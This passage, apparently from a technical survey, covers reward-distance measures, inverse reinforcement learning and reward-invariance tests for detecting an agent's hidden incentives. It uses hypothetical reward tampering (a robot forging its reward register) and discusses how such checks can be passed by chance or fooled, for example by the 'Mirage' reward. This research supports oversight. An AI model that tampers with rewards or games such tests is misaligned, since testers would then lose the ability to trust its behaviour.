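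In the next task, an agent accelerated left or right along a line to reach the middle. The team compared EPIC with two alternatives of their own on a pair of equivalent reward functions. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. Correlating the returns of whole runs gave 0.56, because the runs started in states with different potentials. Searching for the closest equivalent copy gave 0.58, because the search was inexact. The full set of comparisons took 31 hours with this search, but under two hours with EPIC, or 17 seconds with EPIC at lower precision.

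The most demanding experiment used a maze in which the agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The team learned reward functions by four methods, measured how far each function was from the true reward, and then trained new agents on each learned function. They repeated the distance measurement with steps sampled from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They also moved the wall to make a second maze, which was not used to learn the reward functions. Returns are calculated with the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

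| Reward function used for training | EPIC, random policy | EPIC, expert policy | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons of runs | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
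| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good return in both mazes. The two rewards learned from demonstrations show the risk of judging a reward by one agent. The method that produced them trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well (−5.43 and −5.05), but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards did poorly.

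Mirage is a reward function the team built to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. A random policy rarely gets there and an expert has no reason to go, so both samples make Mirage look nearly perfect. The mixture sometimes gets around the wall and then wanders, which is enough to reveal the difference. Gleave and colleagues conclude that any method that only samples a reward function's outputs gives no information about steps outside the sample. A proxy can have the same kind of flaw, in a place that only a strong optimizer would find.

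### Steps that cannot happen, and steps nobody sampled

EPIC computes its averages over all pairs of states, including pairs the agent could not move between in a single step. This is deliberate, because a step that is impossible in one environment might be possible in another. But a learned reward function has had no training on impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A neural network's reward for such a step is close to arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the averages.

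Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to pick realistic next states:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ a state that can follow s′. The last term can still contain impossible steps, because S″ need not be reachable from S′, but these are usually close to possible ones. In a simulated robot-arm task, with steps sampled from a random policy, EPIC put a reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than one learned from labels (0.182). But agents trained on the first reward scored 32.8 and agents trained on the second scored 82.3, so EPIC ranked the two rewards in the wrong order. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works badly where all nearby steps have almost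 the same reward, because noise then dominates the comparison. DARD also assumes that the environment will not change.

A related problem arises when the tester has only a record of past steps and cannot query the reward function for others. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) test how missing steps affect EPIC in a world of eight states. They shaped one reward function with 1,000 random potentials. The shaped versions should all have the same canonical form, and they did when the record included every step. With about a third of the steps missing, the canonical reward for a single step had a standard deviation of 2.84 across these versions. With 77% missing, the standard deviation was 7.36, though the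 unshaped reward for every step was 1.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' own measure, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes averages over the steps that follow one another in the record. These averages no longer cover the same states, which would leave some shaping behind, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel it. Nyanhongo and colleagues show that when steps are missing, the remaining shaping error, relative to an upper bound on the size of the canonical rewards, is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD, where M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward. These are worst cases, and the proof assumes that almost no ordinary forward steps are missing, but the experimental results are consistent with this order. One test used the distances to identify which agent a reward function came from, in seven domains with four kinds of reward each. SRRD was significantly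 more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and than DARD in 24.

### STARC and the objection to EPIC's bound

Skalse and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They call a measure sound if there is some constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

The left-hand side is the loss, measured by R₁, from switching from π₁ to π₂, and the bracket is the gap between the best and the worst policy. A sound measure therefore guarantees that a small distance means a small loss relative to that gap. They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, and neither is any similar measure that removes only potential shaping and scale.

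A made-up game shows how this can be true alongside the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, even though the two seem to conflict. In each round, an agent presses a left or right button, and then a fair coin is flipped. Both reward functions give 100 for heads and −100 for tails. R₁ adds 1 for pressing left, and R₂ adds 1 for pressing right. The agent can't influence the coin, only which button it presses, and the two functions reward opposite choices. Yet they are almost identical by EPIC's measure, with a correlation of 0.99995 and a distance of only 0.005.

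With a discount of 0.5, an agent that optimizes R₂ loses 2 in return, as measured by R₁, which is everything it could have gained. EPIC's bound allows a loss of up to 32, so it holds. Raising the coin payments to 1,000 reduces the distance to 0.0005 but increases the size of the rewards tenfold, so the bound stays at 32. EPIC therefore limits the loss relative to the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the part that depends on the agent is tiny. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss as a share of the achievable return is what matters in practice. For a tester this seems right, since a large payment that no policy can affect has no bearing on behavior.

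Their remedy is a family of measures called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC measure removes redistribution over next states as well as potential shaping, then divides out the scale and takes a distance. The simplest canonical form uses the values V^π of any fixed policy π, such as pressing buttons at random:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

The average is over the next states that actually follow s and a. In the button game, the coin payments average out to zero, leaving 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right under R₁, and the reverse under R₂. The distance between the two reward functions is therefore the largest the measure allows.

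Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure is both sound and complete. Completeness means that if the distance is large, there is some switch between policies that does not lower reward under R₂ but lowers it substantially under R₁. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way. Any other measure that is sound and complete agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so it is unlikely to be fundamentally better under this definition of regret. The theorem does not give a value for U, so a tester cannot use it to set an acceptable distance.

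In 49,152 comparisons of reward functions in small random environments, the measured distance correlated with regret at 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure above. Distances are harder to measure in larger environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate them from samples, and their estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was about 0.9 on a scale that runs to 2, although the correct distance was 0. They attribute the error to noise that can only increase the estimate. The copy was still the closest of the candidates, so the ranking was usable. Nyanhongo and colleagues also object that computing V^π can take about as much work as the training that a direct comparison is supposed to avoid.

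### Comparing a reward function with a person's ranking

All these measures need a second reward function to compare with, and often nobody has one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's ranking of sample runs instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient counts the pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order (P) and in opposite orders (Q). With no ties, it is

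(P − Q)/(P + Q)

which runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for complete agreement.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings therefore disagree on one of the six pairs of options, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1, because both rankings put the three certain outcomes in the same order. Comparing rankings that leave out gambles can therefore miss a reward function that encourages the wrong risks.

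Positive scaling does not change the coefficient. Potential shaping leaves it unchanged only if the runs in each pair start from the same state or the same distribution of states. Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid game. Participants picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking came from the game's own score, so the study did not test how well the method works with a real person's inconsistent judgments.

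### Using a distance in a reward-invariance test

Testers can use the distance most directly to check their own work before blaming the agent. Suppose that, in the two-room world, a tester means to add potential shaping to R but forgets the discount and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The rewards for the four steps, in the order of the table, become 0, 12, −8 and 0. The best policy is now to go to the kitchen and stay there, so even an honest agent would change its behavior and fail the test. EPIC gives a distance of 0.36 between the original and changed rewards, whereas correct shaping would give 0.

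Which measure to use depends on the planned change. EPIC can be computed without knowing how the environment works, but it assigns a positive distance to redistributing reward over next states, which is harmless while the transition probabilities stay fixed. STARC assigns this change a distance of zero. Both can assign a positive distance to a change that keeps the best policy but reorders the worse ones, so a positive distance calls for a closer look but doesn't prove there is a mistake.

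A distance of zero can also mislead, because both measures divide out the scale. Doubling a reward function gives a distance of zero from the original but changes the behavior of an agent that chooses partly at random. A tester can catch this by stopping before the scaling step and checking whether the canonical forms are equal. This check follows from the theorems on such agents, although none of these papers proposes it. STARC's canonical forms are equal exactly when the reward functions differ only by potential shaping and redistribution, which are the changes that preserve partly random policies. In the two-room table, the forms differ by a factor of two, so the check detects the doubling.

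Researchers can also use a distance to compare a learned reward function with a trusted reference, without training any agents. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this when the true rewards are available. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning brought models that compute rewards from images substantially closer to the true reward, as measured by EPIC.

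But a large distance does not reliably predict poor results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tracked methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, on two sets of simulated control tasks. EPIC distance from the reference reward had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 on one set and +0.08 on the other). This does not conflict with EPIC's bound, which only limits the loss when the distance is small. The sampled steps also came from already competent policies, and such a sample can miss a lot, as the maze experiment showed.

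All these comparisons require rewards that the tester can look up or compute. If a robot writes a 10 into its own reward register, the designer's reward function stays the same, so comparing that function with the intended one would not reveal the tampering. The tester would need to measure how far the robot's effective objective is from the intended reward. That objective isn't written out in a trained policy, so the tester would first have to infer it from the robot's behavior, which only partly determines it.

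## What behavior reveals about an agent's objective

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behavior and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem back to 1964, when Kalman asked whether optimal behavior reveals the costs that a controller is minimizing. Inverse reinforcement learning is the obvious way for a tester to look for an effective objective that differs from the one the designer set.

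### Many rewards for one policy

Suppose an observer watches the delivery robot take the corridor on every run. Let x be its reward for delivering the parcel and y its reward for finding the courtyard gate shut. The corridor is worth 0.81x and the courtyard 0.9 × (0.75x + 0.25y), so the corridor is at least as good whenever y ≤ 0.6x. The designer's rewards, x = 10 and y = 0, meet this condition. The rewards x = 0 and y = −1 also meet it, but they describe a robot that is indifferent to parcels and only avoids shut gates. The condition also holds for x = −10 and y = −10. With these rewards, the robot loses 10 at the end of every run, and it takes the corridor because that delays the loss by one step.

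Setting both rewards to zero also works, because every policy is then equally good and whatever the robot does is optimal. Brown, Schneider and colleagues make this point in *Value Alignment Verification* (2021). Even if an observer requires the observed policy to be the only optimal one, a suitable reward function is easy to construct by giving 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for any other. In 2000, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the candidate that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. That rule selects one reward function, but it gives no evidence that the agent actually has it.

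### Invariance and ambiguity

We can treat an agent's behavior as the output of a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then swapping R₁ for R₂ leaves the policy the same, and even an observer who knows the whole policy cannot tell which of the two the agent has. So the changes that preserve the behavior of a given type of agent are exactly the changes that its behavior cannot reveal. Skalse and colleagues say that the policy determines the reward function "up to" these changes, which makes the reward function identifiable up to them.

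The theorems on which reward changes preserve which policies also describe what an observer can learn about the reward from an agent's behavior. An observer watching a Boltzmann-rational agent, which acts partly at random, can detect every change except potential shaping and redistribution, because how often the agent makes worse choices shows how much worse they are. If the agent is optimal, the observer may miss any optimality-preserving change.

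Ambiguity is harmless if it makes no difference to what the observer wants to know. Let g be the function that computes the wanted answer from a reward function. The data source f is good enough for g if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of reward functions. The same condition compares two data sources. If it holds for f and g but not the other way round, f is strictly less ambiguous than g.

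Suppose two raters compare runs of the delivery robot. One always picks the better run, while the other picks it with a probability that depends on the gap in return, by the same kind of formula as a Boltzmann-rational agent. Under the designer's rewards, an open-gate courtyard run returns 9, a corridor run 8.1 and a shut-gate run 0. Another reward function might give less reward for arriving by the corridor, so that the corridor run returns only 5. The perfect rater ranks the three runs in the same order under both reward functions, but the robot should take the corridor under the first and the courtyard, which returns 6.75 on average, under the second. With a temperature of 1, the noisy rater prefers the open-gate run to the corridor run 71% of the time under the first and 98% under the second, so the noisy rater's choices can be used to distinguish the two reward functions.

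Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. If the noisy rater compares all possible stretches of behavior, including single steps, the data determine the reward for every step that can happen. Perfect comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they are consistent with any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and the zeros at zero. The result for the noisy rater requires unlimited data and mistakes that follow the formula exactly, and real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow it exactly.

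An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by combining two data sources, if each rules out some reward functions that the other doesn't. But in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar reward changes undetected, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments.

### Watching the agent in several settings

Cao and colleagues work out how much this helps for entropy-regularized agents, which trade reward against randomness. They assume that the reward depends on the state and the action, and that the observer knows the policy, the discount, the temperature α and the transition probabilities. Even then, the observer can pick any value v(s) for each state, and the reward function

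r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

makes the observed policy π optimal. Counting unknowns shows why. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The difficulty is that an action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of what follows, and the policy shows only the two combined.

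A second discount can separate them, because it changes the weight of what follows. In the three-state world, the agent moves from A to B or C and stays there. Let a be the extra reward for moving to B instead of C, and b the extra reward per step for staying in B instead of C. The lead of B over C is then

a + bγ/(1 − γ)

which is a + b at a discount of 0.5 and a + 3b at 0.75. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the agent moves to B on 73% of runs when its discount is 0.5. The logarithm of the odds gives a lead of 1, and many pairs of a and b fit.

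| a | b | Lead of B, discount 0.5 | Lead of B, discount 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −4 | 1 | −7 |

If the same agent moves to B on 99.3% of runs at a discount of 0.75, the lead at that discount is 5, and the only values that still fit are a = −1 and b = 2, which are the differences in the original rewards.

Cao and colleagues prove that two discounts, or two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, identify the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. In the three-state world, the difference is not quite sufficient. Adding 5 to both moves out of A does not change behavior at either discount, since the agent leaves A exactly once whatever it does. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains such failures through potential shaping. Identification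 fails if shaping in each environment can turn two candidates into the same reward function. Here a potential on A alone is enough to do this, because no step ever enters A. If the agent could also wait in A, that potential would add a different amount to waiting at each discount, and the ambiguity would disappear.

A tester who controls part of the reward can learn more about an agent's objective. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose own reward for each state is unknown, and let the observer add a known reward to it. In every state the person can stay forever or move permanently to a reference state worth 0. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 to them, on a scale from −1 to 1. With nothing added they stay, so its worth is at least 0. With −0.5 added they leave, so it is at most 0.5. With −0.25 added they stay again, which narrows the range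 to between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task, meaning each choice of added rewards, halves the range and can test every state at once, so ten tasks find every reward to within about 0.002. Because the added rewards have known sizes, the observer also learns the scale of the person's rewards. Only a constant added to all the rewards stays undetectable across all possible tasks.

The same search could measure a misaligned incentive, although Amin and colleagues do not discuss tampering. A robot that can write a 10 into its reward register gets 9 by doing so. If the tester slowly raises the office's payment x, the robot goes back to delivering when 0.81x passes 9, at a payment of about 11.1. From that switching point, the tester can infer that the robot had an alternative worth about 9, even without knowing about the register. Unlike a reward-invariance test, this search uses reward changes that are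 meant to alter behavior.

### When the environment changes

Deployment usually differs at least slightly from the environment in which the tester watched the agent. Redistributed rewards that are harmless in training can then change the agent's behavior, as in the example of the sticking courtyard gate, and Skalse and colleagues proved that the average rewards can shift by any amount. Suppose the gate is open on only half of all runs in deployment. Rewards of 115 for finding it open and −315 for finding it shut then average −100, while rewards of −85 and 285 average 100. Both pairs average 7.5 in training, so a robot with either pair takes the corridor there. In deployment, the robot with the first pair still avoids the gate, while the robot with the second always heads for it.

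The redistribution theorem applies to anything that can be calculated from the returns of actions, including all the policy types discussed so far. So watching the agent for longer in the training environment does not help. Running a reward-invariance test there does not help either, because the agent's response to the changed rewards also depends only on averages under the training probabilities.

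The theorem shows that such reward functions exist, but a trained agent may be unlikely to have one. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a guarantee needs to hold only within a limited set of reward functions, such as those that are zero almost everywhere, if the true reward function probably belongs to that set and the method searches only that set. But this requires an extra assumption about the agent that its behavior in training cannot confirm.

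The theorem also needs rewards that depend on the next state, but some ambiguity remains even when they do not. An observer who knows the reward function only up to potential shaping, averaged over the old probabilities, may be wrong in the new environment by

γ(E_old[Φ(S′)] − E_new[Φ(S′)])

for each state and action (this follows directly from the shaping formula). The error is no longer completely arbitrary, but it can still change which action is best.

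### Separating goals from errors

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

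Any reward function fits any policy if the observer can choose the planner freely. The delivery robot may want to deliver parcels and plan well, it may want parcels to go undelivered and plan so badly that it always does the opposite of what would achieve this, or it may want nothing and take the corridor by fixed habit. Watching it in more environments does not settle which explanation is true, because a perfect planner with reward function R and a perfectly backward planner with −R act identically everywhere. An assistant that has to act on an unknown reward function therefore risks at least half of the worst possible loss, whichever policy it chooses.

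Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, does not settle which planner and reward function produced an agent's behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any program for a sensible pair can also compute the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into a planner that always returns it, paired with a reward of zero. The program for this absurd explanation is therefore never much longer than the program for the sensible one. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds little length, because it takes only two minus signs.

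They also conjecture that the sensible explanation is likely to be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to say exactly how biased a person is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short.

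Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable mistake. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Unlike observers of people, testers of artificial agents also usually know that training favored policies with high reward, which makes a perfectly backward planner implausible. This knowledge helps less in distinguishing ordinary errors from unwanted goals. If the delivery robot starts taking the courtyard, it may have come to overestimate how often the gate is open (an estimate of 95% would be enough to make it switch), or it may have acquired some reward for being outdoors.

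### When the assumptions are wrong

If observers must make assumptions, it matters how small errors in those assumptions affect the reward function they infer. Skalse and Abate (2023) consider an observer who assumes one rule for how rewards produce behavior while the agent follows another. They ask whether the inferred reward function still has the same optimal policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies correctly.

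- An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no protection against any error in that assumption.
- An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still gets the optimal policies right if the agent gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance. To get the whole ranking right, the agent must really be Boltzmann-rational, though its temperature can differ from the assumed one.
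- An observer who assumes entropy regularization gets the whole ranking right only if the agent really is of that type. Again, the observer can be wrong about the temperature.

Under any of these assumptions, an observer who has the wrong discount or transition probabilities can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose the agent in the three-state world has a discount of 0.5 and moves to B on 73% of runs, but the observer thinks its discount is 0.75. The observer looks for rewards with a + 3b = 1 and may settle on a = −5 and b = 2. At the agent's real discount, those rewards favor C over B by 3, which is the opposite of the agent's preference. Skalse and Abate find this result surprising because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

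Their standard is strict, since it requires the optimal policies or the ranking to be exactly right. They expect a nearly correct discount to lead to a nearly correct reward function, but do not prove it in that paper. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behavior led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors. They also cite work showing that being wrong about which options the agent had can be catastrophic. An observer who did not know about the robot's maintenance panel would make this mistake.

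### Checking alignment without identifying the reward

A tester may only need to know whether an agent's reward function is close enough to their own. Brown and colleagues call checking this value alignment verification and compare it to a driving test. They count a policy as aligned to within ε if, from every state, its expected return under the tester's reward function is at most ε below the best possible.

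Watching actions is not enough to prove even this, because an agent that acts at random may give the right answer every time by luck. With two actions in each state, one of them right, it passes ten questions about once in 1,024 attempts, and no finite number of questions brings the chance to zero. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the agent is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function. If that function is also a weighted sum of features the tester knows, such as the color of a grid square, a few questions can be enough. In one grid with a goal and water to avoid, two questions about which of two paths the agent prefers could verify any such agent. In a driving simulator, one test was perfectly accurate with six questions when a program simulated the human. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, a test was 72% accurate.

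A tester who can build environments needs only two, and the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of known features. The tester rescales their own reward function so that the worst state has reward 0 and the best has reward 1. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. If a state's rescaled reward is 0.6, an agent that shares the tester's values is indifferent between staying and gambling when p = 0.6. Decision theorists use the same method to measure utility with lotteries.

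The two environments set p slightly below and slightly above each state's reward, at a distance of

δ = ε(1 − γ)/2

With δ = 0.05, the agent should stay when offered a 55% chance of the best state and gamble when offered 65%. If it makes the expected choice in every state of both environments, its rescaled reward for each state is within δ of the tester's. Brown and colleagues prove that it is then aligned to within ε in every environment with the same states and reward function. The test always takes two environments because it only checks whether each reward is within a given range. Identifying the rewards would take more environments as the required precision increased.

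The result is consistent with the theorem on redistribution because the rewards here depend only on the state and the tester chooses the transition probabilities. A higher discount requires greater precision. For ε = 1, δ is 0.05 at a discount of 0.9 and 0.005 at 0.99, so the tester has to set δ for the highest discount the agent will face.

The other assumptions are demanding. The tester must know their own reward function, control the transitions in every state and read the agent's entire policy in both environments. The agent's reward function must also be the same in the tests as elsewhere. The proof divides by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest rewards, so it does not cover an agent whose reward is the same everywhere. Such an agent could pass every test by chance and then do anything in deployment.

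Rationality is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and a partly random agent violates it. For example, a Boltzmann-rational agent might have a temperature of 1, a discount of 0.9 and exactly the tester's rescaled rewards. In the state worth 0.6, staying is worth only 0.45 more than a 55% gamble, so the agent stays 61% of the time. It would fail the test even though it has the right reward function, so the result would be a false alarm.

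## How the test is run and what a failure means

Like Brown and colleagues' alignment check, a reward-invariance test can fail an agent just for acting partly at random, so the tester has to settle on a type of agent before changing any rewards. No published protocol seems to cover the whole test, but the theory suggests six steps:

1. Assume a type of agent, such as one that always takes the best action or one that acts partly at random.
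2. Choose a reward change that leaves that type's behavior the same. For a partly random agent, this means potential shaping, or scaling the reward and the temperature together.
3. Choose the point of application, meaning the place in the reward process where the change takes effect.
4. Let the agent adapt to the change.
5. Compare its behavior with that of control agents, which go through the same process with the original rewards.
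6. Check the difference against a threshold set before the test.

Where the reward change is applied matters because a reward often passes through several stages. An office sends the delivery robot a number, a register stores it, and the training software reads the register. A change at one stage affects only what has already entered the process, so doubling the office's reward exposed the robot with the forged register entry, but doubling the register's output did not.

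### Giving the agent a chance to respond

Most agents need a reward only during training. Afterward, developers usually freeze the policy, which then chooses actions based on what it observes. If a tester doubled, reversed or deleted the reward, a frozen delivery robot would still take the same route. It would pass every reward-invariance test, but the results would provide no evidence about its incentives.

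Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, make this exact. They count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and heads left or right. The ground is icy, so it goes where it intended with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that heads right finds the cheese with probability

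0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and one that heads left finds it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap. A mouse that knows about the change now heads left. One that doesn't know still heads right, and finds the cheese only 30% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues draw this as a graph with two kinds of node. Object-level nodes stand for what happens in a single run: the mouse's choice, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism node, which stands for the rule that governs it. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule and the probabilities p and q. Moving the cheese by hand in one run, after the mouse has finished learning, is an object-level change, which the mouse cannot adapt to. Changing q for every run is a mechanism change, which the mouse can learn about from repeated trials.

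*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls a change "pre-policy" if it comes before the agents settle on their policies, and "post-policy" if it comes after. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) adds cases in which each agent knows about some changes but not others. For example, raters may know about a new scoring rule when the model they rate does not. A reward-invariance test needs a pre-policy change that the tested agent can learn about.

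One way to provide this is to retrain the agent under the changed reward. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is. They compare the policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat behaves as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Retraining therefore tests the training process by showing what policies it produces under the changed reward, which is only indirect evidence about the original policy.

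The tester also has to choose whether to retrain from scratch or continue from the old policy. An agent trained from scratch has no old habits, but it may never find the maintenance panel that the old robot found. An agent that continues from the old policy has already found the panel, but if it has stopped exploring, its behavior may stay the same no matter how the reward changes.

The other way is to change a reward that the agent reads at run time. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a numerical reward after each response, then prompted them again with all their earlier responses and rewards. The responses improved as this record grew. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes the general setup, in-context reinforcement learning, as a frozen model whose policy changes because its context changes. A tester can rescale the rewards in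 the record without retraining the model. But a model that copied its earlier responses and ignored the rewards would pass the test as trivially as the frozen robot.

A pass therefore counts as evidence only if the agent also responds to a change that should alter its behavior, such as reversing the sign of the reward. The tester makes this change in a second experiment, applying it at the same point as in the first and giving the agent the same opportunity to adapt.

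### Incentives that do not scale with the reward

Suppose the agent has adapted. Simple algebra, rather than any published theorem, shows what scaling the reward can then reveal. Let the effective objective be

aR + B

where R is the expected return from the reward the tester controls, a is the tester's scaling factor, and B is anything else the agent optimizes that does not scale with a. Take two options:

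| Option | R | B | Total at a = 1 | Total at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

The agent picks X under the original reward and Y under the halved one. An agent that optimized R alone would pick X both times. The switch comes where the two totals are equal:

a = (B_Y − B_X) / (R_X − R_Y) = 1.5/2 = 0.75

Doubling the reward would not have revealed B here, since X would win by 10 to 7.5. Scaling the reward down reveals a B that the reward currently outweighs. If B currently outweighs the reward, the reward has to be scaled up instead. This is the case for the robot with the maintenance panel, since its forged entry keeps its value whatever a is.

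The test cannot detect some incentives at any scale. If B favors the option that R already favors, no positive a changes the choice. The same is true if two options tie on R and B breaks the tie. If B scales along with R, the objective is aR + aB = a(R + B), which ranks the options the same way for every positive a, so the test cannot detect any objective that scales as a whole.

Potential shaping is the safest change across types of agent, but it cannot reveal a separate incentive B either. It lowers the return of every policy by Φ(s₀), so the ranking by R + B stays the same. Shaping gives a signal only if the agent discounts differently from the tester or doesn't receive some of the shaping rewards, for example because it overwrites a register. A tester who suspects a separate incentive has to scale the reward instead.

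But B isn't always a misaligned incentive. The drift penalty in language model training and the randomness bonus in an entropy-regularized agent are both examples of B. They stay the same size when the rewards double, so agents trained with either one change their behavior.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) contains another innocent example, based on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A method called MATE encourages cooperation with a token of fixed value. Suppose a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. By the paper's formula, cooperating is individually rational if the token is worth at least 1, the larger of 1 − 0 and (5 − 3)/3. Doubling the game's rewards raises this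 threshold to 2, so a token worth 1.5 is no longer enough.

### Rescaled penalties in a prompt

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, came close to running a reward-invariance test at run time. Two copies of a language model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with the penalties stated in the prompt. If both players cooperated, each got a penalty of 2, and if both defected, each got 6. If only one defected, that player got 0 and the other got 10. Han and colleagues multiplied all the penalties by ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000. They ran 10,000 games with five models in five languages, telling each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

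The constant affected all five models, though in theory it should have had no effect. The gap between a model's highest and lowest cooperation rates ranged from 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64 for Grok 4.20. Noise alone would produce some gap, so the team shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. For every model, a gap as large as the real one was very rare (p ≤ 0.0025). The team also reran Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at four scales, and its cooperation rates changed by at most 4 points, compared with a gap of 19 in the main experiment.

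Han and colleagues note that scaling the penalties should have no effect only if the model cares about nothing but the stated penalties and their numerical form makes no difference. The prompt also contained a story about a criminal interrogation and a line describing the player as selfish or cooperative. Either could act as a separate incentive that does not scale with the penalties. In line with this, the effect of the character line depended on the scale. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more if told they were cooperative.

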